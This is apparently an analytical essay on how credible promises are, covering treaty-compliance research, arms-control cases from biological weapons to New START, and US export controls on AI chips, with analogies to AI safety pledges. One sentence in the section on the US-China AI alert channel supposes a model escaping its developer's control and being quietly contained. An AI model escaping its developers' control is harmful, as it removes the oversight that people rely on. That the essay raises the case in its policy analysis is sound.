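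A government that accepts Article VIII of the IMF's Articles of Agreement promises, among other things, not to restrict the payments its residents make to foreigners for everyday trade. It cannot formally withdraw that promise, and the IMF does not directly reward governments for accepting. Beth Simmons argued in 2000 that governments accepted to reassure markets, where breaking the promise would damage their reputation. Allowing for economic conditions, she found that accepting lowered the chance of restrictions by up to 27 percentage points.

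von Stein (2005), in *Do Treaties Constrain or Screen?*, re-examined Simmons's data on 133 IMF members between 1967 and 1997. In the raw figures, countries that had signed imposed restrictions in 26% of the yearly observations, compared with 76% for those that had not. But the countries that eventually signed had changed their behaviour first. About four years before signing, the share with restrictions began to fall sharply, from 70% to 31%. The IMF generally urged countries to sign only after they had removed most of their restrictions. Von Stein therefore thought that signing mainly screened out countries that were unlikely to comply.

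Some reasons for signing are hard to measure, such as how strongly a government believes in open markets. Von Stein built a model that estimates how much these reasons affect both signing and compliance. With this model, her estimate of the effect of signing fell to about 13 points, and she concluded that the treaty itself did little to constrain governments.

Simmons and Hopkins (2005), in *The Constraining Power of International Treaties*, answered that a treaty can screen and constrain at the same time. A government that worries about its reputation has good reason to test whether it can manage without restrictions before it promises to do so, so the reforms it makes before signing might also be an effect of the treaty. Von Stein had anticipated this reply, pointing out that countries complied best in the year they signed and less well later, which is not what we would expect from governments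 trying to protect their reputations.

Simmons and Hopkins also showed that von Stein had changed several things in the statistical model at once. They ran different versions of the model to see which change had reduced the estimate. They then paired new signers with very similar countries that had not signed, and found matches for 42 to 47 of the 66 signers they studied.

| Method | Estimated fall in the chance of restrictions | 95% confidence interval |
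|---|---|---|
| Simmons's model | 26 points | 20 to 32 |
| Simmons's model with von Stein's way of handling time | 12 points | 8 to 17 |
| Von Stein's model without hidden reasons | 16 points | 3 to 31 |
| Von Stein's model with hidden reasons | 13 points | −4 to 29 |
| Paired countries | 24 points | 4 to 43 |

(The first four rows are for a country one year after its last restriction, and the fifth is for the year after signing.)

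Allowing for hidden reasons lowered the estimate by only about three points. Most of the difference between Simmons's and von Stein's results came from other choices, especially how each allowed for the time since a country had last imposed restrictions. Pairing similar countries does not settle the dispute, because two countries can match on everything in the data and still differ in how determined their governments are. In a later review of research on treaties, Simmons herself called the available methods for dealing with selection "highly imperfect".

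All five estimates are well below the raw difference of 50 points. Much of the good behaviour of signatories therefore seems to come from which countries sign, though signing probably adds something. Selection also affects how much states promise. In *Careful Commitments*, Chiba, Johnson and Leeds studied alliance treaties signed between 1815 and 2003 and found that alliances among democracies were more likely to include a duty to consult, as opposed to a firm promise to fight. They think democratic leaders expect to suffer more for a breach and so promise only what they are likely to deliver. A state that fears for its reputation can build an excellent record by making only modest promises. An AI developer could do the same by promising only the tests it already runs.

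### Which other promises does a breach affect?

George Downs and Michael Jones argued in *Reputation, Compliance, and International Law* (2002) that a state has several reputations, for different subjects and sometimes for different partners. If a government breaks a trade agreement because its steel industry is collapsing, other governments may doubt its promises on trade, particularly any that would hurt the same industry. But they have little reason to doubt that it will defend an ally, since a weak steel market does not affect that promise and the government may value the alliance far more than the trade agreement. On this view, a state can break minor agreements without making its major ones much less credible, so fear for its reputation deters it less than it would if the state had only one.

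Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo's results partly support this. Yielding over territory greatly increased the chance of a new territorial challenge, but yielding over other matters had a much smaller and statistically insignificant effect on that chance.

The most direct evidence on promises comes from Averell Schmidt's *Damaged Relations* (2023). Schmidt compiled data on all treaties registered with the United Nations to study what happens to a state after it withdraws from one. Governments' reactions differed widely, even though withdrawal is public and any of them could have concluded that the state was unreliable. The other members of the abandoned treaty later ratified fewer agreements with the state that had left, which Schmidt attributes to their own experience of the withdrawal. The effect appeared within security, economic, human rights and environmental cooperation. It also spread from one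 subject to another, more so when the withdrawal had larger material consequences.

Downs and Jones therefore seem right about small breaches but less so about damaging ones. Schmidt's finding also matters for escape clauses, because a state can follow a treaty's withdrawal procedure exactly and still lose the trust of partners who had relied on it to stay. Similarly, if a developer openly withdraws a safety promise, the staff or officials who had relied on that promise may react more strongly than the wider public, even if the developer was free to change its policy.

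One state's withdrawal could also encourage others to leave. In *When Trump withdraws from global agreements, will the public follow*, Arias reports that public support for cooperation around the world remains largely intact and thinks the recent American withdrawals are unlikely to be followed by a wave of others. Even if few other states leave, governments may still trust American promises less than before.

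### Does a new leader get a clean record?

Gibler treats a record as belonging to the leader who made it, so it stops counting once that leader has gone. Narang and LeVeck assign it to the country, arguing that alliances usually outlast the people who sign them and that many leaders leave office before anyone knows what to expect of them. Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo tested whether a reputation for resolve depends on the leader staying in office, and found no statistically significant difference between cases where the leader who had backed down was still in power and cases where that leader had left.

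Renshon, Dafoe and Huth (2018) ran survey experiments that varied who had been in charge when a country acted. They found that reputations attach to both countries and leaders, and that a leader's own record matters more when the leader has more influence over the decision. Survey respondents are not heads of government, but the finding fits how states treat their alliances. Kimball and Alatassi describe research by Leeds, Mattes and Vogel on two-member alliances between 1919 and 2001, which found that violations by non-democracies were nearly four times as likely after a new leader with a different base of support took over, while a similar change in democracies had no observable effect.

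A partner can thus give more weight to a country's record when institutions limit what a new leader can change. The same applies to companies. If one founder can decide whether to keep a safety promise, the record to examine is the founder's, and it will be of little use once somebody else takes over.

### A tough state and a trustworthy one

A reputation for resolve does not make a state's promises of restraint believable, and it can conflict with a reputation for keeping promises. Suppose a government breaks an agreement limiting its weapons to show a rival that it will not give in to pressure. The rival may become more careful about challenging it, but will also have less reason to sign the next agreement with it. Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo's figures on states that backed down are therefore not evidence that a state that kept its promises will be believed. Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo say that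 their results do not settle how general a state's reputation for honesty or reliability is.

The research on debt, alliances and treaties is more relevant to promises about AI. In all three areas, actors that broke commitments usually still found partners, but often fewer of them or on worse terms. The partners they had let down reacted most strongly, and breaches made under pressure were easier to forgive. These findings are averages over very different cases, and selection effects make the size of the penalty uncertain. They still count against the view that only present power and interests matter, at least for promises.

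A penalty that fades restrains a promiser much less than the permanent distrust in the simplest models. With a discount factor of 0.9, a permanent loss of 1 a year outweighs any one-off gain below 9. If the loss instead starts at 1 and falls by 0.1 each year, reaching zero after ten years, the pattern Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo assumed for resolve, the discounted losses total only about 3.7. A gain of 4 would then be enough to make the promiser break its word.

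## What does the arms-control record show about restraint and trust?

Averages over loans and treaties don't show the circumstances in which a state kept or broke its word. Arms control is the closest precedent for promises of restraint over AI, because rivals who distrust one another agree to give up something that might bring them an advantage. They have made such agreements with thorough, partial and no inspection.

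### Biological weapons

In November 1969 President Richard Nixon announced that the United States would give up biological weapons, destroy its stocks and keep only defensive research, such as work on vaccines. He did not ask the Soviet Union to do the same first. He had little reason to go back on his word, since his advisers doubted that germs would be much use in battle and the country already had nuclear weapons to deter an attack. By 1973 the army had destroyed its stocks.

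The Biological Weapons Convention, which opened for signature in 1972, bans states from developing, producing or stockpiling biological weapons. It did not provide for inspections. A state that suspected cheating could complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto. The Soviet Union joined the convention and then expanded its biological weapons programme, which eventually employed tens of thousands of people. Much of the work was hidden in Biopreparat, a network of supposedly civilian institutes set up in the early 1970s.

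Outsiders saw only fragments of this. In 1979 anthrax killed at least 66 people in Sverdlovsk, a city with a military biology laboratory. Soviet officials blamed tainted meat, and Western scientists argued for years over whether to believe them. American officials suspected cheating throughout the 1980s but could not prove it. In 1989 Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of a Biopreparat institute, defected to Britain and described the programme. President Boris Yeltsin admitted to it in 1992.

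The Americans had kept their promise, but it earned them little trust among Soviet weapons scientists. Ken Alibek, a deputy head of Biopreparat who moved to the United States in 1992, later wrote that he and his colleagues had not believed Nixon's announcement and had assumed the Americans were just hiding their work better. A laboratory that makes vaccines looks much like one that makes weapons, so neither side could build a reputation for compliance that the other had reason to trust.

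Even the exposure of the Soviet programme did not lead to lasting inspections. Russia, Britain and the United States agreed in 1992 to visit one another's sites, but the visits stopped within a few years and never included Russia's military laboratories. In 2001 the United States rejected a draft inspection protocol for the convention, arguing that inspectors would expose defence and commercial secrets without catching a determined cheat.

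### Concessions that a hostile state would refuse

The political scientist Andrew Kydd offers one explanation of why Nixon's gesture reassured so few people in Moscow. In *Trust, Reassurance, and Cooperation* (2000), he models two states that do not know each other's motives. A state is trustworthy if it would rather cooperate with a cooperative rival than exploit it. Either state can begin with a concession, but the concession builds trust only if it is a *costly signal*, an act that an untrustworthy state would not imitate because it would lose too much by doing so.

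A simplified version with invented numbers shows why the size of the concession matters. Suppose being trusted is worth 4 to a peaceful state, because it can stop arming, and 6 to a hostile one, because it can exploit a rival that has lowered its guard. Suppose also that a hostile state loses twice as much as a peaceful one by giving up the same weapon, because it had hoped to use it.

| Concession | Loss to a peaceful state | Loss to a hostile state | Who would make it |
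|---|---|---|---|
| Retiring obsolete weapons | 0.5 | 1 | Both |
| Withdrawing useful forces | 3.5 | 7 | Only the peaceful state |
| Disarming almost completely | 5 | 10 | Neither |

With these numbers, a concession reassures the rival only if it costs the peaceful state between 3 and 4. The rival learns nothing from a smaller concession, and even a peaceful state won't risk a larger one. If both kinds of state lost equally, no concession would work, because the hostile state gains more from being trusted and so would accept a larger loss. States therefore have to give up something that an aggressor would miss more than a defender would.

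Like a kept promise, a concession raises a rival's confidence even if a hostile state would make it on rare occasions. Signing the Biological Weapons Convention gave no reassurance, because a state that intended to cheat gave up nothing by signing.

Kydd applies the model to Mikhail Gorbachev, the last Soviet leader. In December 1988 Gorbachev announced that he would cut the Soviet armed forces by 500,000 troops and withdraw several tank divisions from Eastern Europe. The next year he let the communist governments there fall. A leader planning to attack Western Europe would have wanted to keep both the tanks and the territory, and Western politicians who had dismissed Gorbachev's speeches began to change their minds.

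Stephen Brooks and William Wohlforth read the same events differently, arguing that economic decline drove the Soviet retreat. If so, a hostile government that could no longer afford its army might have made the same cuts, and the cuts revealed less about Soviet intentions than Kydd supposes. This doesn't make his model wrong, but anyone using it needs to know how badly the other side wanted what it gave up, which rivals tend to conceal.

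### The withdrawals of 1991

On 27 September 1991 President George H. W. Bush announced that the United States would destroy all its ground-launched short-range nuclear weapons and take tactical nuclear weapons off its ships. He invited the Soviet Union to take similar steps but did not wait for a treaty. Gorbachev announced comparable measures eight days later, and Yeltsin added to them in January 1992. By some estimates the two sides withdrew up to 17,000 weapons from deployment. The first treaty to cut their long-range weapons, by contrast, had taken nine years to negotiate.

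Neither leader had much reason to cheat. Nuclear artillery had lost most of its purpose once Germany had reunited and Soviet troops were leaving Eastern Europe. After the failed coup in Moscow that August, both governments also worried that unauthorized people might get hold of warheads scattered across the collapsing Soviet Union. Each could watch some of the other's withdrawals, particularly from foreign bases and ships, but neither could check how many warheads the other destroyed afterwards.

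Starting in 2004, American officials said publicly that they doubted Russia had carried out all its pledges, and Russia denied it. Nobody could settle the dispute, because the two sides had not exchanged inspectors or figures for how many weapons each started with. In 2023 Russia began stationing tactical nuclear weapons in Belarus, three decades after removing them from there.

Promises without inspection thus worked quickly when both governments wanted to get rid of the weapons and each could stop if the other did. But they left Russia with no way to prove its compliance once relations worsened. A state that expects to need such proof would do better to let its rival count the weapons at the start, while it still has nothing to hide.

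### Nuclear testing, from 1958 to the present

Although no treaty required it, the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union stopped testing nuclear weapons in late 1958 while they negotiated a ban. At the end of August 1961, the Soviet Union announced that it would resume testing, and within two months it had exploded the largest bomb ever built. The Soviets must have begun preparing well before the announcement. President John F. Kennedy said the following March that the United States had learned never again to offer a moratorium without inspection.

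The negotiators then could not agree on how many inspections to allow. Seismologists could not always tell a small underground explosion from an earthquake, so the Americans wanted to inspect the sites of suspicious tremors. In 1963 they asked for seven inspections a year. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, who regarded inspectors as likely spies, offered three. The treaty they signed that year banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, where each side could detect them from afar, but both countries continued testing underground.

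Gorbachev began a unilateral moratorium in 1985 and ended it in 1987 because the United States had kept testing. A third attempt to stop testing has lasted much longer. The Soviet Union last tested in 1990, the United States in 1992, and China in 1996, when the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty opened for signature. Since 1998 only North Korea has openly tested, most recently in 2017. The treaty is still not in force because it lacks nine of the ratifications it requires, including that of the United States. Russia withdrew its ratification in 2023. The Russian government blames the United States for the treaty's failure to enter into force in Kommersant's *Договор, не испытанный временем* (2026), a report for the treaty's thirtieth anniversary.

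By late 2026 this moratorium was under more strain than at any time since it began. The United States accuses China of conducting a nuclear test in June 2020 with a force of about ten tons of explosive, less than a thousandth of the Hiroshima bomb. Daryl Kimball, who heads the Arms Control Association, an American group that campaigns for arms control, notes in its *The CTBT at 30* (2026) that data from the treaty's monitoring network and from civilian seismic stations are inconclusive. Inspectors could visit such a site at short notice if the treaty were in force. President Donald Trump has threatened to resume American testing "on an equal basis" with others.

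Trump's threat makes American restraint conditional on Chinese and Russian restraint, which nobody can verify at very low yields. American officials conclude that the promise is worthless. Announcing an event at the United Nations in October, the US mission called the norm against testing "an illusion created by an unverifiable treaty". Kimball draws the opposite lesson and wants the nuclear powers to open their test sites to one another. The United States and China may have discussed this. According to the Arms Control Association's *Nuclear-Weapon States Consult as Trump Talks Denuclearization* (2026), CNN reported that the Trump administration had talked about reciprocal visits to test sites and that China had proposed visits to weapons laboratories. Senior Chinese officials denied making any such proposal.

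Better instruments might narrow the disagreement. *U.S. Mimics "Decoupled" Nuclear Detonation By Blowing Up A Tunnel Conventionally* (Trevithick, 2026) describes an experiment in which American scientists set off ordinary explosives in a tunnel to learn how to detect a "decoupled" nuclear test, which takes place in a cavity large enough to muffle the shock.

Reputation and the fear of prompting other countries to test have kept the nuclear powers from setting off large test explosions for three decades, without a binding treaty. Every government would know about such a test within hours. But a test with a yield of a few tons can pass for an earthquake or a quarry blast, so a clean record on small tests means only that nobody has proved a violation.

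### The INF Treaty

In the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987, the United States and the Soviet Union promised to give up all ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. They destroyed 2,692 missiles by 1991 under the watch of inspectors, and inspections continued until 2001. It was one of the best-verified promises states had ever made. Russia's temptation to break it grew after the inspections ended. China and other countries on Russia's borders were free to build such missiles, and Russian leaders complained about this in the 2000s.

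In 2014 the United States accused Russia of testing a forbidden cruise missile, which it later identified as the 9M729. The treaty let a party test a missile intended for ships from a fixed launcher on land. American intelligence officials eventually said they thought Russia had first flown the missile well beyond 500 kilometres from a fixed launcher, then flown the same missile a shorter distance from a mobile one. Each test could look legal on its own, but together they let Russia develop a mobile missile of forbidden range.

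Russia replied that the missile's range was just under the limit and accused the United States of its own breaches, including missile-defence launchers in Romania that Russia said could also fire cruise missiles. For years the Americans disclosed little of their evidence, partly to protect how they had collected it. NATO's members jointly declared Russia in violation only in December 2018, more than four years after the first public charge. The United States left the treaty in August 2019 and within weeks tested a missile with a range the treaty had banned. Russia promised not to deploy such missiles first, then announced in August 2025 that it no longer considered itself bound by that promise.

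A country's intelligence services may be sure of a breach that the rest of the world can't assess. Reputation then does little to deter cheating, because a country that cheats loses trust only among those who believe its accuser. Joint or neutral inspectors could have measured the Russian missile. Russia displayed one in January 2019, but American officials did not attend, and a static display isn't reliable evidence of a missile's range.

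The United States had its own reasons to want to leave, since the treaty kept it from matching China's missiles. Russia had given it a justification, so it could leave with little damage to its reputation. When a party no longer likes a bargain, escape clauses and accusations of cheating both tend to become more attractive.

### The Iran nuclear deal

Under the 2015 agreement with six world powers, Iran promised to enrich uranium to no more than 3.67%, far below the level needed for a bomb, and to stockpile no more than 300 kilograms of it. In return, the powers agreed to lift many of their sanctions. The International Atomic Energy Agency, the UN's nuclear inspectorate, monitored Iran's facilities continuously and repeatedly reported that Iran was keeping to the main limits.

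On 8 May 2018 President Trump took the United States out of the deal and restored the sanctions. He had campaigned against it, arguing that its limits expired too soon and that it left out Iran's missiles and support for armed groups. The withdrawal was public, so monitoring played no part in detecting it. The Senate had not ratified the deal as a treaty, and 47 Republican senators had warned Iran's leaders in 2015 that the next president could revoke it "with the stroke of a pen".

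Iran stayed within the limits for about a year and then exceeded them in steps. By April 2021 it was enriching uranium to 60%, close to weapons grade. When President Joe Biden tried to revive the deal, Iran asked for a guarantee that no later president would leave it again, and his negotiators could not give one. Israel and the United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025, and another war followed in 2026. According to Xinhua's *Trump says U.S. no longer seeking agreement with Iran* (2026), Trump said on 1 December that he no longer wanted an agreement, because the Iranians "haven't lived up to what they were supposed to be doing".

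Israel and Iran had been enemies for decades, so it would be too much to blame the wars on the American exit from the deal. But the exit clearly affected later bargaining, because Iran's negotiators now treated an American signature as good for one presidency at most. Even very thorough inspections could not prevent this, since the inspectors monitored only Iran. The American half of the bargain depended on each president choosing to keep it, and the second had openly said that he would not.

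### The end of New START

New START, which took effect in 2011, limited the United States and Russia to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads each. It allowed up to 18 inspections a year and regular data exchanges. Inspectors could choose a missile and count the warheads on it, but the host could cover the warheads to hide their design.

Inspections stopped in 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed. In February 2023, a year into its full-scale war in Ukraine, Russia suspended its participation but promised to stay within the limits. The United States could still count silos, submarines and bombers by satellite, but not the warheads inside each missile. The State Department later reported that Russia might have slightly exceeded the warhead limit for part of 2024, but could not confirm it.

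In September 2025 President Vladimir Putin offered to observe New START's limits for another year after the treaty expired if the United States did too. Trump said it sounded like a good idea, but the two governments never formally agreed to it. *Trump's Nuclear Deal has a Three-Body Problem* (Averre, 2026) reports that Trump instead promised to "just do a better agreement" that would include China. New START expired in February 2026, and no binding limits on the US or Russian arsenal have replaced it. China has less to gain from a limit because it has more than 600 warheads, while the United States and Russia each have more than 5,000 (*Trump, Xi and Putin hold rare 3-way talks on nuclear risks*, Brandon Sun, 2026).

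Presidents Trump, Xi and Putin met in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026. They repeated that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought" and announced a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks. Similar dialogues have been easy to break off. The Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026) reports that Washington ended its talks with Moscow after the invasion of Ukraine, and that American arms transfers to Taiwan led China not to follow up a 2023 meeting. The new statement sets out no steps toward limits. According to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026), Putin acknowledged that its goals were not ambitious and that nobody would be forced to comply.

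Russia's promise to respect the New START limits after 2023 was somewhat credible while it lasted, because loading thousands of extra warheads would have taken time and might have been discovered. The United States could use the promise to estimate Russia's warhead total roughly but not exactly, and the estimate became less reliable each year after the last inspection.

### Why thorough inspection is so hard to agree on

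Rivals accept inspection less often than its benefits would suggest, and Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman explain why in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2020). Monitoring has to reveal enough to show that a state is complying, but the same information can help its rival attack it. If no level of monitoring is both thorough enough for one side and safe enough for the other, both keep arming, even though both would save money by stopping.

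Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a state would gain 4 by cheating and lose 9 in future trust if caught. Inspectors then need at least a 4/9, or 44%, chance of catching it to deter cheating. Suppose also that the agreement is worth 2 to a state that keeps it, and that inspections certain to catch every breach would expose secrets worth 3. If this harm rises in proportion to the chance of detection, the state will accept a chance of up to 2/3, or 67%, so anything between 44% and 67% suits both sides. But if those inspections would expose secrets worth 5, the state will accept no more than 40%, and no agreement is possible.

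That gap reopens when a state has more to lose from a damaged reputation. If it would lose 18 in future trust by being caught, a 22% chance of detection is enough to deter it, and it can tolerate that much inspection. Reputation can therefore replace some inspection, but not all of it, because a state that is sure it won't be caught risks nothing by cheating, however much it values its reputation.

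Coe and Vaynman test their theory on Iraq after the 1991 Gulf War, the great powers between the world wars and the Cold War superpowers. They estimate that these arms races account for almost 40% of the world's arming over two centuries. Iraq destroyed most of its forbidden weapons in 1991 without letting inspectors witness it, so it could not prove later that they were gone. It also obstructed the inspectors, and Saddam Hussein had some reason to fear what they learned. American intelligence services had used the inspections to spy on his government, and the United States bombed Iraq in December 1998, just after the inspectors left.

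The theory fits the other cases fairly well. Khrushchev would not accept seven inspections a year, and the United States would not open its biological laboratories. New START's negotiators avoided the problem for missiles, which are large, few and easy to tell from civilian goods, and whose silos the other side had already located. The theory is less useful for explaining the collapse of the Iran deal, where inspection worked but a new president ended the deal anyway.

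Vaynman and Tristan Volpe extended the argument in *Dual Use Deception* (2023). They argue that agreements are hardest to design when a technology has two features. Its military and civilian forms look alike, so only intrusive inspection can tell them apart, and it is used throughout the economy and armed forces, so such inspection also reveals a lot of other information. AI seems to have both. The same chips in the same building can train a medical model or a military one, and an inspector who looked closely enough to tell which might learn how to copy the model.

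### What states have promised one another about AI

In November 2024 Presidents Biden and Xi Jinping made the first notable promise between the two leading AI powers, affirming that humans must keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Britain, France and the United States had made a similar pledge in 2022. Outsiders cannot verify these pledges, because states guard their nuclear command systems more closely than almost anything else. The wording would also allow a president to make the final decision personally but in ten minutes, relying entirely on an AI system's judgement that an attack was under way.

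So far neither side appears to have had much reason to break this promise, since few leaders want to give up the decision. That could change if a government came to fear a strike fast enough to kill its leaders before they could respond. The Soviet Union had that fear in the 1980s and built Perimeter, a partly automatic system to ensure retaliation, though the system reportedly left the last step to officers on duty.

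In September 2026, during Xi's state visit to Washington, the US and Chinese governments agreed to hold a regular dialogue on AI and to set up a channel for warning each other about incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes almost identical wording from both governments, except that the White House used "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". They agree about what they promised, but they did not promise much. *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) notes that the summit ended without a formal AI agreement.

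Shortly before the visit, Lim and Kok (2026) reported in *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* that the proposed alerts would cover AI incidents that threaten national security, and that mistrust was an obstacle. Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, later said each side should be able to send prompt warnings about serious incidents involving its own models. As of mid-November, the two governments had not said publicly who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

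Each government can easily see whether the other attends the dialogue and answers its calls. China failed that test in February 2023, when its defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon. It is much harder to tell when the other government has failed to send a warning. If a Chinese or American model escaped its developer's control and the developer contained it quietly, the other country's government might never find out, and the developer's own government might not either.

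A government could be strongly tempted to stay silent, because an alert would reveal to a rival what the model can do and how its safeguards failed. The rival might use that information to copy the model, attack it or argue for tighter export controls. An early and embarrassing warning would therefore be good evidence in Kydd's sense, since a government interested only in advantage would not have given it. A warning about a minor fault that the press had already reported would provide almost no evidence.

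A third pledge followed in Shenzhen in November. In AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), Bessent describes it in three ways within a few sentences: humans should be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes, AI should not be autonomous for "major military actions", and no "major military operation" should start without a human. The first version would cover a drone choosing a single target, but the last might not. Until both governments publish a text, each can choose the version that suits it.

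Armies already have reasons to prefer the narrow reading. In Ukraine both sides jam the radio links between drones and their pilots, so a drone that can finish its attack without a pilot is more useful. A commander in a war between China and the United States would face the same pressure, and an enemy examining the wreckage could seldom tell whether a person had approved the strike. Bessent said competition over AI would not affect the pledge. By early December 2026 there was no public sign that either government had broken any of the three promises, or had faced a case in which keeping one would have been painful.

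## What do export controls show about keeping to a stated rule?

The US and Chinese governments have not yet had to give up much to keep their pledges on AI. Export controls are a harder test, because every refused licence blocks a sale that somebody wanted to make. A government has to keep applying its rule when trade is tempting, and firms have to obey it when customers are waiting. The law punishes firms that disobey, but very little stops the government from changing the rule.

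### CoCom and the submarine propellers

In 1949 the United States and its allies set up the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls, or CoCom, to keep militarily useful goods from the Soviet bloc. Its members agreed on lists of forbidden goods by informal consensus, and each government enforced the lists at home. The committee could not punish a member that failed to enforce them.

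Japan's export controls rested largely on trust. In 1969 a Tokyo court ruled that the trade ministry had no legal authority to block exports for strategic reasons. The ministry kept blocking them, and exporters rarely objected, according to the Nomos Corporation, a Washington firm that studied the Japanese system about twenty years later.

Toshiba Machine, a company just over half owned by the electronics group Toshiba, broke that trust in the early 1980s. According to King's College London's *The Toshiba-Kongsberg case* (2014), it sold eight machines to a Soviet trade organisation with links to the KGB. The first four, ordered in 1981 for $17.4 million, could carve ship propellers nine metres across. Four smaller ones followed in 1983 for $10.7 million. Smoother propellers make a submarine quieter and harder to track. CoCom banned exports of milling machines that could move a tool along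 more than two axes, so Toshiba Machine told the ministry that its nine-axis machines had only two. Kongsberg, a Norwegian state-owned arms maker, supplied the computer controls and told its own government that they were for simpler equipment.

There are two accounts of how the sale came to light. In one, an employee of the small Japanese trading company that had arranged the deal reported it to CoCom. In the other, the US Defense Department noticed that Soviet submarines had become quieter and traced the change back to the sale. Neither government's licensing office caught it, because both had relied on the exporters' own descriptions.

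The court penalties were small. The Los Angeles Times' *Toshiba Unit, 2 Executives Guilty in Export Case* reports that the company paid a fine of 2 million yen, about $15,700, and that two executives received suspended sentences. The time limit for prosecuting the sale of the machines had run out, so the convictions covered only later shipments of parts and software. A Foreign Ministry official thought the sentences were light because this was a first offence.

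The trade ministry did much more damage by barring Toshiba Machine from exporting to communist countries for a year. King's College London puts the lost business at over $100 million, compared with sales of about $28 million to the Soviet shipyard. If profit margins were similar on both, the deal made financial sense only if the company thought its chance of being caught was below about 28%. Senior executives at the parent company also resigned, although the parent said it had known nothing about the deal. Norway closed Kongsberg's trading company.

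Members of Congress smashed a Toshiba radio with a sledgehammer. The Reagan administration opposed punishing the two firms by statute. In a September 1987 document, it said the real problem was weak national control systems, which allied governments had to fix (Reagan Library, 1987). Congress nevertheless passed a trade act in 1988 that banned imports from Toshiba Machine and barred its parent company from most federal contracts, both for three years.

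Japan did change its system, giving the ministry clear legal authority to restrict exports for security reasons and raising the maximum prison sentence from three years to five. The Nomos Corporation counted 103 officials working on export licensing in 1988, up from 40 a year earlier, and nearly 2,200 companies that had set up internal compliance programmes. These figures measure effort rather than how many illegal sales still got through. Toshiba Machine may have been unusual mainly because it was caught, since a Norwegian report also named firms in France, West Germany and Italy as suspected violators (Los Angeles Times' *Illegal Sales to Soviets Probed by Norway*). There was also little time to test the reforms, because the Soviet Union collapsed in 1991 and CoCom disbanded in 1994.

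### The chip rule of 2022 and the allies who joined it

On 7 October 2022 the United States began requiring licences to sell China advanced AI chips and the equipment for making them. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security gave a security rationale for the rule, writing in *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022) that such chips can be used for "weapons of mass destruction, military modernization, and human rights abuses". Three weeks earlier Jake Sullivan, then the national security adviser, had said that staying a couple of generations ahead of rivals was no longer enough, and that in technologies like this the country needed "as large of a lead as possible".

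The United States needed allies to make its controls on chipmaking equipment work. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the most advanced lithography machines, which print circuits onto silicon, and Japanese firms make much of the other equipment in a chip factory. If these companies had filled the orders that American firms had to refuse, the rule would have moved business abroad without slowing China much. In January 2023 the Dutch and Japanese governments privately agreed to impose their own controls. Japan's took effect that July and covered 23 kinds of equipment. The Dutch controls followed in September, and neither country's rules named China.

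An ally in this position has to guess how long the American rule will last. Suppose, with invented numbers, that matching a US control costs an ally 1 in lost sales and is worth 3 to its security if the United States keeps the control, and nothing otherwise. The ally should match the control if it sees at least a one-in-three chance that the United States will keep it. If the control is worth only 1.2, that chance must be at least 83%. A little doubt about the United States would therefore lead allies to drop marginal controls but keep the most valuable ones. The Dutch case looks something like this. The Netherlands has never licensed ASML's most advanced machines for China, but ASML kept selling older models there, and China provided more than a third of its revenue in 2024.

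### Reversals in 2025 and 2026

In January 2025, in its last days, the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have sorted the world's countries into tiers with different access to American chips. Industry and several partner countries protested. In May, just before companies had to comply, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule, but it did not formally rescind most of it until November 2026 (Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026)).

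The rules for the H20 changed more quickly. Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, had designed this chip for China to stay within the American limits. In April 2025 the administration told Nvidia that it now needed a licence to sell it there, citing the risk that the chips would end up in Chinese supercomputers. The administration reversed this policy three months later, as Becher describes in *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China*. Howard Lutnick, the Commerce Secretary, linked the change to a deal over Chinese magnets, which American factories needed. In August President Trump confirmed that Nvidia would give the government 15% of its revenue from the chip in China. But Beijing discouraged its companies from buying the chip, and Nvidia sold only about $50 million of H20s in the following quarter, so the government's share would have been less than $8 million.

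That autumn the two governments openly traded concessions on export controls. In September the United States extended its restrictions to companies at least half owned by firms on its blacklist. In October China announced sweeping controls on rare earths, metals that makers of magnets, cars and weapons depend on. After Trump met Xi Jinping at the end of October, each side suspended its new rule for a year.

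The next decision concerned a much more powerful chip, the H200. On 8 December 2025 Trump announced that Nvidia could sell it to China if the government received 25%. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities*, issued in January 2026, ended the presumption that officials would refuse a licence and introduced case-by-case review. Applicants had to show, among other things, that the Chinese buyer screened its own customers and that an independent laboratory in the United States had tested the chips. The US Constitution forbids taxes on exports, but chips made in Taiwan had to enter the United States for this testing, so the government could collect the 25% as an import tariff.

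By 11 May 2026 the bureau had approved the transfer of 879,868 H200s and comparable AMD chips to companies with Chinese ties, about a quarter of the number requested. These figures come from a House committee report described in Broadband Breakfast's *Treasury Secretary Says No Further Restrictions are Needed for Nvidia Chip Exports* (2026). The bureau approved 150,000 chips for Tencent and 75,000 for Alibaba, although the Pentagon says both have ties to the Chinese military.

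Few of these chips reached China at first. In July Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the bureau, told Congress that exports had been "minimal" (AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026)). China was holding the chips up with its own import licences. James (2026) reports in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* that it let in a limited number in August. Nvidia announced on 17 November that it had sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips to China in its third quarter and had then stopped shipping (Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026)).

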